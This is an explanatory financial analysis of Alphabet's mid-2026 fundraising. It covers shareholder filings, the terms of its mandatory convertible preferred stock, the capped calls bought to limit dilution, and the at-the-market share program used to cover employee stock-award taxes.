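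The best public data on Alphabet's shareholders are the quarterly filings that managers with at least $100 million of US-listed stock must submit. These filings first revealed Berkshire's stake. The filings for June 30 were due in mid-August. They show how many Class A and Class C shares each manager held that day, and comparing them with the March 31 filings shows which managers held more.

Form 13F filings do not show how a manager got its shares. A fund that bought a million shares in the offering looks the same as one that bought a million on Nasdaq in April. A hedge fund that bought in the offering and sold a week later may not appear at all, and the filings leave out short positions. The sale was also small relative to Alphabet's existing stock. A manager that held 1% of the company and bought 1% of the offering would have increased its holding by only about half a percent, which is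 hard to distinguish from a quarter's ordinary trades. Index funds have to buy more Alphabet stock whenever index providers raise its share count, so an increase in their holdings does not show that they took part in the offering.

Alphabet sold equal numbers of Class A and Class C shares, so a manager whose holdings of both classes rose by the same number of shares may well have bought in the offering. However, investors may have been free to order just one class, in which case many buyers' holdings would not show this pattern.

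Outsiders can trace part of Berkshire's second-quarter purchases to the June deal only because Alphabet announced the private placement. Berkshire's filing doesn't show whether it bought any of its other new shares in the public offering.

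## The $19.3 billion of preferred stock that converts into shares

Alphabet sold 385 million depositary shares at $50 each in June 2026, for $19.25 billion before fees. Half are Series A (GOOGM), which convert into Class A shares, and half are Series B (GOOGN), which convert into Class C shares. Alphabet expects both series to convert on May 15, 2029. Until then, both pay a dividend of 6.25% a year, or $3.125 on each $50 share.

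Holders of preferred stock receive dividends before ordinary shareholders do. They usually receive a fixed rate and have no regular vote. When preferred stock is convertible, holders can usually choose whether to exchange it for ordinary shares. Alphabet's preferred stock is mandatory convertible, so holders must take the shares even if the price has fallen sharply.

Each $50 depositary share represents one twentieth of a $1,000 preferred share. Computershare, a company that keeps shareholder records, holds the preferred shares and passes on the dividends. The small unit suits individual investors, and the arrangement keeps Alphabet within its charter, which lets the board issue up to 100 million preferred shares. Alphabet needed 19.25 million preferred shares at $1,000 each, but would have needed 385 million at $50 each.

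### How many shares holders will receive

The number depends on the average price of the ordinary stock shortly before conversion. For each $1,000 of Series A, Alphabet will deliver:

- 2.8160 Class A shares if the average price is below $355.11
- $1,000 worth of Class A shares if it is between $355.11 and $444.05
- 2.2520 Class A shares if it is above $444.05

The initial price is almost exactly what public investors paid for Class A shares that week, and the threshold price is 25% higher. For Series B, Alphabet will deliver at most 2.8420 and at least 2.2740 Class C shares per $1,000, which implies an initial price of about $351.86 and a threshold price of about $439.75.

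The average covers 20 trading days, which should run from April 16 to May 11, 2029. Each day's price is an average that gives larger trades more weight. The long window makes the result harder to manipulate and limits the effect of any single day, but it also makes "$1,000 worth of shares" approximate. If the average is $400, the holder gets 2.5 shares, and if the stock has fallen to $380 by the day the shares arrive, they are worth $950.

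If the stock instead stays at its average price, the holder gets 2.8160 shares worth $817 at $290, 2.5 shares worth $1,000 at $400, and 2.2520 shares worth $1,126 at $500.

Dividends add about $184 per $1,000 over the full term. The August 2026 payment is $12.15 because it covers only 70 days, and each of the 11 quarterly payments after it is $15.625.

### Compared with owning the stock

An investor with $1,000 could instead have bought 2.8153 Class A shares in the public offering. If Alphabet keeps its ordinary dividend at 22 cents a quarter, those shares will pay about $7 by May 2029.

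| Average Class A price in 2029 | Shares received per $1,000 of Series A | Value of those shares | Series A with dividends | $1,000 of Class A stock with dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $235 | 2.8160 | $662 | $846 | $669 |
| $290 | 2.8160 | $817 | $1,001 | $824 |
| $355.11 | 2.8160 | $1,000 | $1,184 | $1,007 |
| $400 | 2.5000 | $1,000 | $1,184 | $1,134 |
| $444.05 | 2.2520 | $1,000 | $1,184 | $1,258 |
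| $500 | 2.2520 | $1,126 | $1,310 | $1,415 |

If the shares end the three years below the initial price, the preferred holder loses as much on them as an ordinary shareholder does, and only the dividends offset the loss. The dividends cover a fall of about 18%, to roughly $290, at which price the holder breaks even.

Between the two prices, the preferred holder gains nothing from a rising stock, because each increase in the share price reduces the number of shares the holder receives. Above $444.05 the holder gains again, but on only about 80% as many shares as an investor who bought ordinary shares, so each further dollar on the stock is worth $2.25 to the preferred holder and $2.82 to the ordinary shareholder. The preferred holder also never recovers the 25% rise between the two prices. Parameter's description of these terms as full participation in gains above $440 is therefore too generous.

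The preferred stock and the ordinary shares return the same amount if the final share price is about $418, nearly 18% above the offering price. The preferred stock therefore returns more than the ordinary shares if Alphabet's stock rises by less than about 5.7% a year, and less if it rises faster. The break-even price is slightly higher for someone who reinvests the dividends, because the preferred stock pays more of its return early.

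It can help to think of the preferred stock as a bundle of simpler investments. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it pays off when the stock ends above that price. If P is the average price in 2029, the shares the holder receives are worth

2.8160 × P − 2.8160 × max(P − 355.11, 0) + 2.2520 × max(P − 444.05, 0)

The holder in effect owns 2.8160 shares, has sold call options on all of them to Alphabet at a strike price of $355.11, and has bought call options on fewer shares from it at $444.05. At a share price of $500, these three positions are worth $1,408, −$408 and $126, which add up to the $1,126 in the table.

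Comparing the 6.25% dividend directly with the interest on Alphabet's bonds is misleading, because the dividend partly pays for the options that the holder has sold, whereas a bondholder gets the full principal back unless Alphabet defaults. Michael Youngworth of BofA Securities, one of the banks that sold the deal, calls mandatory convertibles "yield-enhanced common stock", according to Parameter, and the table supports that description.

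Taxes reduce the preferred stock's income advantage for foreign investors. The US generally withholds 30% of their dividends unless a treaty lowers the rate, and the full 30% would cut the 6.25% dividend to about 4.4%. The tax hardly matters for ordinary Alphabet shares because their dividends are so small.

### What the dividends cost Alphabet

The 6.25% dividend on $19.25 billion of preferred stock comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or $3.5 billion over the full term. Alphabet paid $5.2 billion in ordinary dividends in the first half of 2026, so the preferred stock adds more than a tenth to its annual dividend bill. Yet the $19.25 billion raised was less than half a percent of the company's $4.4 trillion market value.

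Alphabet would have paid only about $140 million in dividends over the same period if it had raised the money by selling ordinary shares at the offering prices. The preferred stock therefore costs roughly $3.4 billion more in dividends. In return, Alphabet may issue fewer shares than the roughly 54.5 million an ordinary sale would have required. The preferred stock will convert into that same number if Alphabet's shares end below the initial prices, but into only 43.6 million if they end above the threshold prices.

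If both classes reach $500, the 10.9 million shares Alphabet avoids issuing will be worth about $5.4 billion, leaving the company about $2 billion better off than with an ordinary stock sale. If they end at or below the initial prices, Alphabet will have paid the extra $3.4 billion without reducing the number of shares it issues. These figures exclude the capped calls Alphabet bought to offset part of the dilution from conversion.

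The dividend looks even more expensive next to a bond after taxes, because Alphabet can deduct interest but not dividends. At the 21% US federal corporate rate, a 6.25% dividend costs as much as bond interest of about 7.9%.

### Why choose this over ordinary shares or bonds?

When Alphabet announced the final terms, it did not say why it chose mandatory convertibles, so any reasons for the choice must be inferred from the terms.

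The main advantage over bonds is that Alphabet never has to repay the $19.25 billion in cash. That matters most if the AI investments go badly. If both share classes traded at $235, Alphabet would settle the whole issue with stock worth about $12.8 billion. With bonds, it would owe the full $19.25 billion, probably when lenders had become more cautious. Missing a preferred dividend is also not a default, whereas missing a bond interest payment usually is.

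Ordinary convertible bonds usually pay low interest because holders can take shares if the stock rises and cash if it falls. The company therefore has to repay the debt when its stock has done badly. Alphabet is paying a higher rate on the preferred stock partly to avoid giving investors that choice.

Alphabet pays for this protection if it does well. At $564 a share, each $1,000 of Series A converts into stock worth $1,270, while a bondholder would receive $1,000. The preferred stock also does nothing for a company that is sure it can repay its debts, and Alphabet held $242 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. The case for issuing it depends on the possibility of a severe downturn or of much heavier spending than Alphabet has planned.

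Mandatory convertibles attract some buyers that ordinary shares don't, including funds that need income, funds that buy only convertible securities, and funds that trade the difference in price between a convertible and the stock. Alphabet was already selling about $31 billion of ordinary shares that week, counting Berkshire's purchase. Selling another $19 billion might have required a larger discount, although a company of Alphabet's size could probably have sold the extra shares without much trouble.

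The choice may also reflect what management expects from the stock. If investors priced the preferred stock fairly, it should cost Alphabet about as much on average as ordinary shares, but more if the stock stagnates and less if it rises quickly. A management team that expects gains of well over 5.7% a year would find those terms attractive. Such optimism would be at odds with the usual suspicion that a company sells stock when its managers think the price is too high. The choice is only weak evidence of optimism, though, because a wish to reach more buyers would explain it equally well.

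### Dividends and seniority

The dividends are due on the 15th of February, May, August and November. Alphabet pays them in cash unless it chooses to pay in shares, in which case Series A holders receive Class A shares and Series B holders receive Class C shares. It must value those shares at 97% of their average price over five trading days, so a $15.625 dividend becomes about $16.11 of stock. The discount helps compensate holders for the trouble and risk of selling the shares.

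A price floor limits how many shares Alphabet can deliver. For Series A, the floor is $124.29, or 35% of the initial price. If the stock falls far enough for the floor to apply, Alphabet must make up the difference in cash, where the law allows.

Alphabet's board can decide not to declare a dividend. The missed amount then accumulates without interest, and until Alphabet pays it, the company cannot pay cash dividends on ordinary shares or buy them back, with some exceptions, including for shares it withholds from employees' stock awards. Holders receive extra shares at conversion for any amount still unpaid in May 2029, again subject to the floor.

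If Alphabet misses six quarterly dividends, consecutive or not, the holders can elect two additional directors. The two series vote together, along with any similar preferred stock that Alphabet issues later. The sixth dividend date is November 15, 2027, so holders could not gain this right before then. They would lose it once Alphabet paid the missed dividends. The right is mostly a formality for a company as rich as Alphabet, but it gives the board a reason not to skip dividends.

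Preferred holders otherwise have almost no say in the company. Even Series A holders get no ordinary votes until they receive their Class A shares, but holders of both series can block a few changes that would hurt them directly. For example, Alphabet needs approval from holders of two thirds of the preferred stock, counting both series, to create a class of stock that ranks above it.

In a liquidation, the preferred holders would be paid after all of Alphabet's lenders but before ordinary shareholders, receiving $1,000 a share plus any unpaid dividends. This seniority helps only if Alphabet is liquidated before May 2029, which is extremely unlikely. It doesn't protect them from the much likelier danger that Alphabet's share price will be lower when the preferred shares convert.

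### Changes to the conversion rates

Alphabet must adjust the conversion rates after certain events that would otherwise shortchange the holders. A two-for-one stock split, for instance, would double both rates and halve the initial and threshold prices. The rates also rise if Alphabet distributes a subsidiary's shares to its stockholders or buys back stock through a tender offer above the market price.

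The conversion rates also rise slightly whenever the quarterly dividend on ordinary shares exceeds 22 cents, the level to which Alphabet had just raised it from 21 cents. Without this rule, the company could pay out cash to ordinary shareholders and leave the preferred holders to convert into less valuable stock.

The conversion terms do not adjust when Alphabet issues shares to employees, uses them to buy another company or sells more of them for cash. Preferred holders therefore bear the effects of the $40 billion program as ordinary shareholders do.

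### Early conversion and takeovers

A holder can convert before May 2029, in lots of 20 depositary shares, but normally only at the minimum rate. On June 9, 2026, 20 Series A depositary shares cost about $1,014 on Nasdaq. A holder who converted them would have received 2.2520 Class A shares, worth around $820, and given up the remaining dividends. A holder who wanted Class A stock would have done better to sell the depositary shares and buy it with the proceeds.

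Converting early makes little sense even if the stock rises sharply. The 2.2520 shares a holder would receive pay about $2 a year in ordinary dividends at the current rate, compared with $62.50 on the preferred stock. A holder who strongly wanted voting rights might still convert early.

Alphabet has no matching right to end the arrangement early. It cannot force holders to sell back their preferred shares, but it can buy the shares in the market or make holders an offer.

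If another company bought Alphabet for cash, holders of the preferred stock would have about 20 days to convert at a special rate. They would also receive the value of the remaining dividends, discounted at 4.09% a year. These terms compensate them for losing those dividends and the chance of a higher share price. The same protection applies if someone acquires more than half of the Class A shares, or if Alphabet's stock is no longer listed on a major US exchange. It generally does not apply if the buyer pays at least 90% in listed stock and the preferred stock becomes convertible into what the buyer paid.

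Alphabet fixed the special rates in advance by date and price. In a cash takeover at $500 a share on May 15, 2027, a Series A holder would receive 2.3180 shares per $1,000, worth $1,159, plus about $120 for the lost dividends. Ordinary early conversion would produce $1,126 and no dividend payment. At a takeover price of $300, the holder would get about $755 for the shares and the same $120. That is still a loss on the original $1,000, because the protection compensates only for lost time and does not cover a low share price.

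These terms are unlikely to matter, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes and few buyers could pay trillions of dollars in cash for the company. The terms are standard, included mainly because investors in convertibles expect them.

### Closing the sale and paying the banks

The sale of each series could close only if the other did. Neither sale depended on Berkshire's purchase, the sale of ordinary shares or the $40 billion program. Alphabet has not explained why it linked the two series, but it may have wanted to keep the split between Class A and Class C even, as it did in the rest of the deal.

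The banks charged $0.4867 per depositary share, or 0.97%, the same percentage as on the ordinary shares. Their fees, including those on the extra securities they bought, came to $93.7 million for each series and $187.4 million in total. Other expenses were about $3.5 million per series.

Thirty-three banks took part: the 31 from the ordinary share sale, plus NatWest and Standard Chartered. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley again took 15% each, with each committing to buy about $2.5 billion of preferred stock across the two series. Davis Polk, again citing LSEG, calls the offering the largest US equity-linked offering in history. Equity-linked securities, such as convertible bonds, are securities whose value depends on a company's stock.

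The over-allotment option let the banks buy another 25 million depositary shares of each series within 13 days of the first issue. The banks used the option without waiting to see how the new securities traded. Cleary Gottlieb already counted it as used in full on June 4, the day before Alphabet issued any preferred stock. As with the ordinary shares, the banks had probably sold the extra securities at the outset.

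### Who bought the preferred stock

Alphabet has not published a list of buyers, but it said in its prospectus that it expected many of them to be funds engaged in convertible arbitrage, which means buying a convertible security and selling borrowed shares of the same company's ordinary stock. These funds aim to earn the convertible's income, and to profit if it is underpriced relative to the stock, without betting much on whether the stock rises or falls.

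Suppose a fund buys 100,000 Series A depositary shares for $5 million, which convert into at most 14,080 Class A shares. If the value of the preferred stock moves about 70% as much as the value of those Class A shares, the fund can hedge by selling about 9,900 borrowed Class A shares. If Class A shares then fall by $10, the fund loses about $99,000 on the preferred stock and gains about the same on the borrowed shares. The fund collects $312,500 a year in preferred dividends and owes about $8,700 a year in ordinary dividends to the lenders of the shares. It also pays a fee to borrow the shares and has to keep adjusting how many it has sold as the 70% changes.

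Such a fund pays Alphabet $5 million for the preferred stock but sells about $3.5 million of ordinary stock at roughly the same time. A large order from arbitrage funds is therefore weaker evidence of enthusiasm for Alphabet than an equally large order from investors who plan to hold the security. Nobody outside the banks knows how much of the $19.25 billion each group bought.

One conventional holder is The London Company, an investment manager. Its Income Equity strategy reported starting a position in the 6.25% preferred stock in its letter for the third quarter of 2026, as Insider Monkey's *Alphabet (GOOGL)* noted. If it started the position in that quarter, it would have bought the stock in the market, not in the June offering. The preferred stock suits an income fund, which might want to own Alphabet but would earn little income from the ordinary shares, which yield about 0.2%.

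### Trading in GOOGM and GOOGN

Both series traded at around $50.70 on June 9, two trading days after they were issued, according to Parameter. That was 1.4% above the offering price and reduced the dividend yield for new buyers to about 6.2%. Class A shares opened the next morning at $364.26, 2.6% above their offering price.

Parameter put the preferred stock's delta, its sensitivity to the price of the ordinary shares, at about 70%. A 2.6% rise in the ordinary shares should therefore have lifted the preferred stock by about 1.8%, to $50.90. The actual price was close enough to suggest that Alphabet had not greatly underpriced the preferred stock, at least relative to its ordinary shares.

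A $50 depositary share converts into at most 0.1408 of an ordinary share, so a $1 move in Alphabet's stock should change the depositary share's price by about 10 cents. A $10 fall in the stock would take roughly $1, or 2%, off GOOGM or GOOGN. Parameter took the 70% figure to mean that the preferred stock moves about 70 cents for every $1 move in the ordinary stock, but that cannot be true of the $50 depositary shares.

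That sensitivity will change as conversion approaches. If Class A shares are trading at $400 in April 2029, GOOGM should be worth about $50 plus the final dividend, and small moves in the Class A price will barely affect it. At $300, GOOGM should move almost one for one with the value of the 0.1408 of a Class A share it is about to convert into.

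## The option contracts Alphabet bought to limit dilution

Alphabet spent $1.01 billion in June 2026 on capped calls to offset part of the dilution from the preferred stock. The contracts could bring Alphabet up to about $3.85 billion in 2029, but they pay only if Class A shares trade above $444.05 or Class C shares above $439.75. Those prices are about 25% higher than what public investors paid in June.

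### How a capped call works

A call option with a strike price of $444 lets its owner buy the stock at that price, so at expiry it is worth $56 a share if the stock is at $500 and nothing if the stock is at $400.

A capped call is a call option with a limit on the gain. Alphabet paid the banks for the capped calls in June and never has to pay them anything more. When the preferred stock converts, the banks will owe Alphabet the amount by which the stock price exceeds the strike price, up to a cap. Alphabet will receive this amount in its own shares unless it chooses cash. Ordinary call options, which have no cap, would probably have cost more than twice as much.

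The capped calls on Class A stock have a strike price of $444.05, which Alphabet confirmed in the Series A prospectus is the threshold price of the Series A preferred stock. Alphabet used the same rule for Series B, which gives a strike of about $439.75 for Class C. The strikes match the threshold prices because above those prices preferred holders receive a fixed number of shares and gain from any further rise at the expense of other shareholders. The capped calls cover that number of shares, 21.68 million Class A and 21.89 million Class C.

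The caps are $532.6704 for Class A and $527.7974 for Class C, exactly 50% above the initial prices. Alphabet described them in its quarterly report as 50% above the public offering prices, which differ from the initial prices by a few cents.

### What Alphabet paid

The capped calls cost about $439.7 million per series, or $879.4 million in total, before the banks used their over-allotment option on the preferred stock. Alphabet then bought more capped calls to cover the extra preferred stock, which brought the total to $1,011 million. Alphabet did not publish a final figure for each series, but an even split would be about $505 million each.

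Both totals equal 5.25% of the preferred stock sold, so the price was apparently set as a percentage and did not change for the additional contracts. Alphabet paid $52.50 for each $1,000 preferred share, or about $23 for each ordinary share the contracts cover. It recovers that cost, not counting interest, if Class A ends at about $467 and Class C at about $463.

### What the banks would owe

If N is the number of shares covered and P is the stock price at conversion, the banks owe

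N × (the lower of P and the cap − the strike)

when P is above the strike, and nothing otherwise. The table applies this to Series A and assumes that Alphabet takes payment in shares.

| Class A price at conversion | Shares issued to Series A holders (millions) | Value owed by the banks | Shares Alphabet gets back (millions) | Net new shares (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 24.06 | $0 | 0 | 24.06 |
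| $444 | 21.68 | $0 | 0 | 21.68 |
| $500 | 21.68 | $1.21 billion | 2.43 | 19.25 |
| $532.67 (the cap) | 21.68 | $1.92 billion | 3.61 | 18.07 |
| $600 | 21.68 | $1.92 billion | 3.20 | 18.47 |

At $444, the stock is five cents below the strike price, so the contracts pay nothing. The drop from 24.06 million to 21.68 million shares comes entirely from the terms of the preferred stock.

At $500, the net 19.25 million shares are worth $9.625 billion, the amount Alphabet raised from Series A before fees. The net shares are worth that amount at any price between the strike and the cap, because the banks' payment equals the preferred holders' gain. The holders keep that gain, but the banks bear its cost instead of Alphabet's other shareholders. For Alphabet, the capped calls in effect raise the threshold price from 25% to 50% above the initial price.

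Above the cap, the payment stays at $1.92 billion, which buys fewer shares as the stock price rises. Net issuance is therefore lowest at the cap and rises slowly above it.

Series B works almost identically. If both classes end at $500, the banks will owe about $2.5 billion in total, and the most they can owe is about $3.85 billion. The actual amounts could differ slightly because the contracts have their own rules for measuring the stock price, which may not exactly match the average used for the preferred stock.

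### How the banks hedge

A bank that sells a capped call loses money if the stock rises, so it normally hedges by buying some of the stock or entering contracts that have the same effect. It can buy far fewer shares than the contract covers, because the contract's value initially moves much less than the stock price. Under a standard option-pricing formula, each $1 rise in Alphabet's stock would have added about 12–16 cents per covered share to the contract's value. The banks could therefore have hedged the whole position in June with 5–7 million shares, worth roughly $2 billion.

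This is why Alphabet warned that the hedging could raise its stock price, or limit a fall, around the time of pricing. The effect was probably small. By October, about 51 million Alphabet shares traded on an average day, based on the sum of the Class A figure from Wallace (2026), *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Stock Jumps 1.1%*, and the Class C figure from Bannon (2026), *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOG) Stock Falls 1.1%*. If trading in June was similar, the banks needed shares equal to little more than a tenth of one day's volume.

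While the banks bought Alphabet shares, convertible arbitrage funds sold borrowed ones to hedge their preferred stock. If these funds took even a sixth of the preferred stock, they would have sold about as many shares as the banks bought. The banks may have traded with some of these funds directly, in which case neither side's hedging would have had much effect on the market.

The banks will keep adjusting their hedges until 2029. Near the end, a bank will need almost no shares if the price is well below the strike or well above the cap, and nearly all the covered shares if it is between them. Around the $444 strike, the banks would have to buy Class A shares as the price rose and sell as it fell, which would tend to exaggerate price moves. Around the cap they would do the opposite, which would tend to dampen price moves.

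Alphabet expects the banks to be active during the final averaging period, the 20 trading days that determine how many shares preferred holders receive. Suppose both classes are at $500 and the banks have hedged entirely with shares. They would hold about 43.6 million shares, deliver about 5.1 million to Alphabet and sell the other 38.5 million. If they sold evenly over the period, they would sell about 1.9 million shares a day, or 4% of the daily trading volume in October. These sales could lower the share price somewhat, and with it the value of the stock that preferred holders receive.

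If the average price is between the initial price and the threshold, sales by the banks that lower it would increase the number of shares preferred holders receive. But the banks would have few shares left to sell if the stock were far below the strike, so this matters mostly when the price is close to the threshold.

The banks' hedging could also move the stock before 2029. If preferred holders convert early or Alphabet buys back some of the preferred stock, Alphabet may end the corresponding part of the capped calls, and the banks would then unwind the matching hedges.

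### If a bank fails to pay

Alphabet paid in advance and holds no collateral, so it depends on the banks still being able to pay in 2029. If a bank became insolvent, Alphabet would be an unsecured creditor with a claim for the value of that bank's contracts at the time. It would probably recover only part of the money, and its shareholders would face more dilution than planned.

Alphabet has not named the banks that sold the contracts or said how it divided the contracts among them, but it disclosed that some of the banks or their affiliates also underwrote the preferred stock. Its total exposure at conversion cannot exceed about $3.85 billion, less than 2% of the cash and marketable securities it held at the end of June.

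The banks are also less likely to fail when they owe Alphabet a lot. That happens only if Alphabet's stock has risen strongly, whereas large banks tend to fail in financial crises, when most stocks have fallen. A bank could still fail for its own reasons while Alphabet's stock was high, but this seems a minor risk compared with the chance that the contracts expire worthless.

### How the contracts appear in the accounts

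Alphabet recorded the $1,011 million cost of the capped calls as a reduction in shareholders' equity. It had recorded $19.03 billion for the preferred stock after fees and expenses, and subtracting the cost of the capped calls leaves the $18.02 billion shown on the balance sheet.

Alphabet does not treat the capped calls as derivatives because they depend only on its own stock and meet certain other accounting tests. Derivatives generally have to be revalued every quarter, with the gains and losses going into profit. The cost of the capped calls will not appear on the income statement, and reported profit will be the same whether they expire worthless or pay the full $3.85 billion.

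The option contracts are also left out of diluted earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares that would exist if securities such as employee stock awards and convertible stock had become ordinary shares. For the second quarter, Alphabet assumed that the preferred stock had already converted, so it added the $86 million of preferred dividends back to profit and counted 16 million extra shares. The preferred stock existed for only 26 of the quarter's 91 days. Over a full quarter at the same conversion rate, the number of extra shares would be about 54.5 million.

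Alphabet did not deduct shares it might get back from the banks. US accounting rules exclude options a company buys on its own stock when counting them would make dilution look smaller. If both classes were at $500, the diluted earnings per share calculation would include about 43.6 million shares for the preferred stock, although Alphabet would issue only 38.5 million net. The difference is about 0.04% of Alphabet's shares, too little to matter to most investors, and would disappear once Alphabet received the shares from the banks.

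### Was the protection worth $1.0 billion?

Alphabet paid about $23 per Class A share covered, which looks reasonable. The Black-Scholes formula, a standard method of valuing options, gives about $19–21, assuming 4% interest and annual stock volatility of 25–35%. Some of the difference is probably the banks' profit, but the formula also tends to undervalue capped calls. Traders usually pay less than the formula's value for options with high strikes, so Alphabet would have received less for giving up gains above the cap.

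Alphabet may not have needed the capped calls. It was selling ordinary shares the same week, and without the capped calls it could have sold about 2.9 million fewer shares and kept the same amount of cash. That would have been certain to reduce dilution, while the capped calls do better only if Class A ends above about $475, which would require a rise of around 10% a year from the offering price. Even in the best case, they would return about 7.3 million shares, or 0.06% of the company.

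The contracts also pay out when shareholders are already doing well. If the stock falls, the preferred stock converts into the maximum number of shares and the capped calls do nothing to help. They make the whole financing more of a bet on a rising stock price:

- **If both classes end at $500**, Alphabet will be about $3.5 billion better off than if it had sold ordinary shares instead of preferred stock, compared with $2 billion without the capped calls.
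- **If both end at or below the initial prices**, it will be about $4.4 billion worse off, compared with $3.4 billion.

The Class A price at which the preferred stock costs Alphabet the same as ordinary shares rises from about $418 to $437. Companies that buy capped calls alongside convertible bonds can often deduct this kind of cost from taxable income as interest. Alphabet probably cannot, because preferred stock pays dividends.

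The stock has since fallen. Wallace reported a Class A price of $344.18 on October 19, and Bannon reported a Class C price of $317.28 four days later. Class C recovered to around $300 in November after a slump in October, according to the German market report *Alphabet Aktie* (2026). Alphabet's stock rose about 7% on November 30, according to *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026), but Class C lost 2.7% in one day soon afterward.

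From $300, Class C would have to rise about 47% to reach the strike, or around 17% a year until conversion. It would have to rise nearly 20% a year for Alphabet to recover the $1.0 billion it paid for the contracts. If the stock were still at $300 at conversion, the contracts would pay nothing and Alphabet would lose the full amount.

The contracts still have value because more than two years remain. The same formula puts that value at roughly half of what Alphabet paid, though the formula is only a rough guide to what a bank would offer. At this price the protection has not been worth its cost. I also think buying the contracts in June was questionable, even at a fair price, because selling slightly fewer shares would have been a simpler way to limit dilution and would have worked whether or not the stock rose.

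## The $40 billion program for selling shares gradually

Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter of 2026, almost certainly through its at-the-market program, which is capped at $40 billion. Investors bought these shares on the open market at the going price, usually without knowing Alphabet was the seller. Alphabet intends to use the money mainly for taxes on employees' stock awards, though most headlines described the whole June deal as money for AI.

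### How the sales work

Alphabet decides from day to day whether to sell shares. When it wants to sell, it tells the three banks acting as its sales agents how many shares to sell in the market and the minimum price to accept. The banks earn a commission of up to 0.5%.

Suppose Alphabet asks the banks to sell 700,000 Class C shares at $340 or more. They sell 500,000 in small orders at an average of $344, and then the stock drops to $338. The banks stop selling, and Alphabet never issues the other 200,000 shares. It receives $172 million, less a commission of at most $860,000.

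Either side can suspend the sales, and the banks have not committed to buying any shares, so Alphabet cannot rely on the program to raise a fixed amount by a fixed date. That makes it a poor way to pay for something urgent, but it is cheaper than a public offering. Selling $40 billion of stock would cost about $1.1 billion at the 2.8% that Alphabet paid in discount and fees in the June public offering, compared with at most $200 million in commissions under the program. The real saving is probably somewhat smaller, because a steady supply of new shares can slightly lower the market price, a cost that does not appear in financial statements.

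At-the-market sales can be quick. Tesla sold $5 billion of stock this way in about a week in September 2020. Alphabet's shares trade heavily enough that the company could probably sell several billion dollars' worth a week without much disruption.

Because of the lock-up, Alphabet could not start selling until it announced second-quarter earnings in late July. Companies also generally avoid selling stock while they know something important that investors don't, so many stop near the end of each quarter and resume after publishing their results.

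The buyers can be anyone trading the stock that day, including index funds, hedge funds, market makers and individuals. New shares are identical to old ones, and a buyer on an exchange does not learn who the seller was, so Berkshire could have bought some of these shares without knowing it. Investors do not place orders with the banks in advance, as they would in an ordinary offering, so the banks have no advance demand to measure and no list of buyers to publish.

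Alphabet reports its share sales quarterly, so investors who bought in late July had to wait until late October to learn how much stock the company had been selling.

The agreement also lets Alphabet arrange forward sales, according to its quarterly report. In a typical forward sale, a bank borrows existing shares and sells them right away, and the company delivers new shares later at a price based on that sale. Alphabet could use one to fix a price months before it needs the cash. It could also sell shares directly to a bank, which would probably want a discount for taking on the risk of reselling them.

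### Paying employees' taxes with new shares

Alphabet pays its employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later if the employee stays. When the shares vest, the employee becomes entitled to them and owes income tax on their full market value. Alphabet has to send much of that tax to the authorities in cash on the employee's behalf.

Alphabet has been covering the taxes on employees' vesting shares by withholding some of the shares. In the first half of 2026, 86 million shares vested, but the number of Class C shares, the class that employees receive, rose by only about 54 million, excluding the June stock sales. Alphabet therefore appears to have withheld about 32 million shares, or 37% of those that vested, and it recorded $10.8 billion for the related taxes.

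The tax bill was $5.9 billion in the first half of 2025, when Alphabet issued about the same number of shares to employees. The increase came almost entirely from the higher stock price, because the tax depends on what the shares are worth when they vest. The shares that vested in the first half of 2026 were worth an average of $165 when Alphabet granted them and roughly $340 when they vested.

Under the program, Alphabet can keep withholding shares and paying these taxes in cash, then sell new shares to replace the cash. The table shows the effect for an employee who receives 100 shares worth $350 each and is taxed at 40%.

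| | Withholding, with tax paid from Alphabet's cash | Withholding, with tax paid by selling new shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the employee keeps | 60 | 60 |
| Tax sent to the authorities | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| New shares Alphabet sells in the market | 0 | 40 |
| Net cost to Alphabet in cash | $14,000 | up to $70 |
| Increase in Alphabet's share count | 60 | 100 |

The employee notices no difference, but Alphabet keeps almost $14,000 it would otherwise have spent. Its other shareholders own a slightly smaller part of a company with more cash.

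Withholding works much like a share buyback. Issuing 60 shares and paying $14,000 in tax leaves Alphabet in the same position as issuing all 100 and immediately buying 40 back for $14,000. Alphabet reported no repurchases in the first half of 2026, but through withholding it in effect spent $10.8 billion on its own stock. Doing that while selling new shares to the public makes little sense, because the company pays fees and gives a discount on the shares it sells. Using the program to pay the taxes mostly avoids this problem. However, Alphabet's board has not withdrawn its buyback authorization, which had $69.5 billion unused at the end of June.

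Many companies use a simpler method called sell-to-cover. The employee receives all 100 shares, and a broker sells 40 of them and sends the money to the employer for the tax. The share count rises by 100 and the market absorbs 40 shares, as in the right-hand column of the table, but the company sells no stock itself. If Alphabet had chosen this method, it would not have needed an at-the-market program for taxes, and the headline total in June would have been about $45 billion. Alphabet has not explained its choice in its quarterly report. The program has the advantage of letting Alphabet spread out the sales, whereas brokers selling to cover taxes usually sell around the vesting date. It also lets Alphabet sell Class A shares, which employees do not receive.

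That flexibility carries some risk because the tax is based on the stock price at vesting, and Alphabet may sell the new shares weeks later. If the stock falls from $350 to $284 in the meantime, Alphabet has to sell about 49 shares instead of 40 to raise $14,000. If it rises to $400, Alphabet has to sell only 35.

The market should easily absorb the extra selling. At the pace of the first half of 2026, replacing all the tax money would require selling about 64 million shares a year, or roughly 250,000 per trading day. That is about 0.5% of Alphabet's average daily trading volume in October.

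### How large is the tax bill?

Estimates put the 2026 tax bill at up to about $30 billion, or three quarters of the program. Alphabet's accounts suggest a lower figure of about $22 billion, if the second half of the year matches the first.

A $30 billion bill would require about $19 billion of taxes in the second half. At $350 a share and a 37% withholding rate, roughly 148 million shares would have to vest by December, about half of the 294 million unvested shares employees held at the end of June. That seems unlikely, because Alphabet expected to recognize the remaining cost of those awards over an average of 2.7 years. The $30 billion figure may be based on a higher stock price or include other costs, such as Alphabet's own payroll taxes on the awards.

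At $22 billion a year, the full program would cover less than two years of taxes. Using the program only to pay taxes would limit the number of new shares issued. If the stock fell, the tax bill would fall too, so Alphabet would need to sell about the same number of shares as before, provided that it sold them soon after the stock awards vest. If Alphabet instead sold the full $40 billion regardless of its tax bill, a lower stock price would mean issuing more shares.

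Alphabet has not committed itself to such a limit. It says that the proceeds are "primarily" for taxes, which leaves room for other uses.

### Did Alphabet raise $85 billion for AI?

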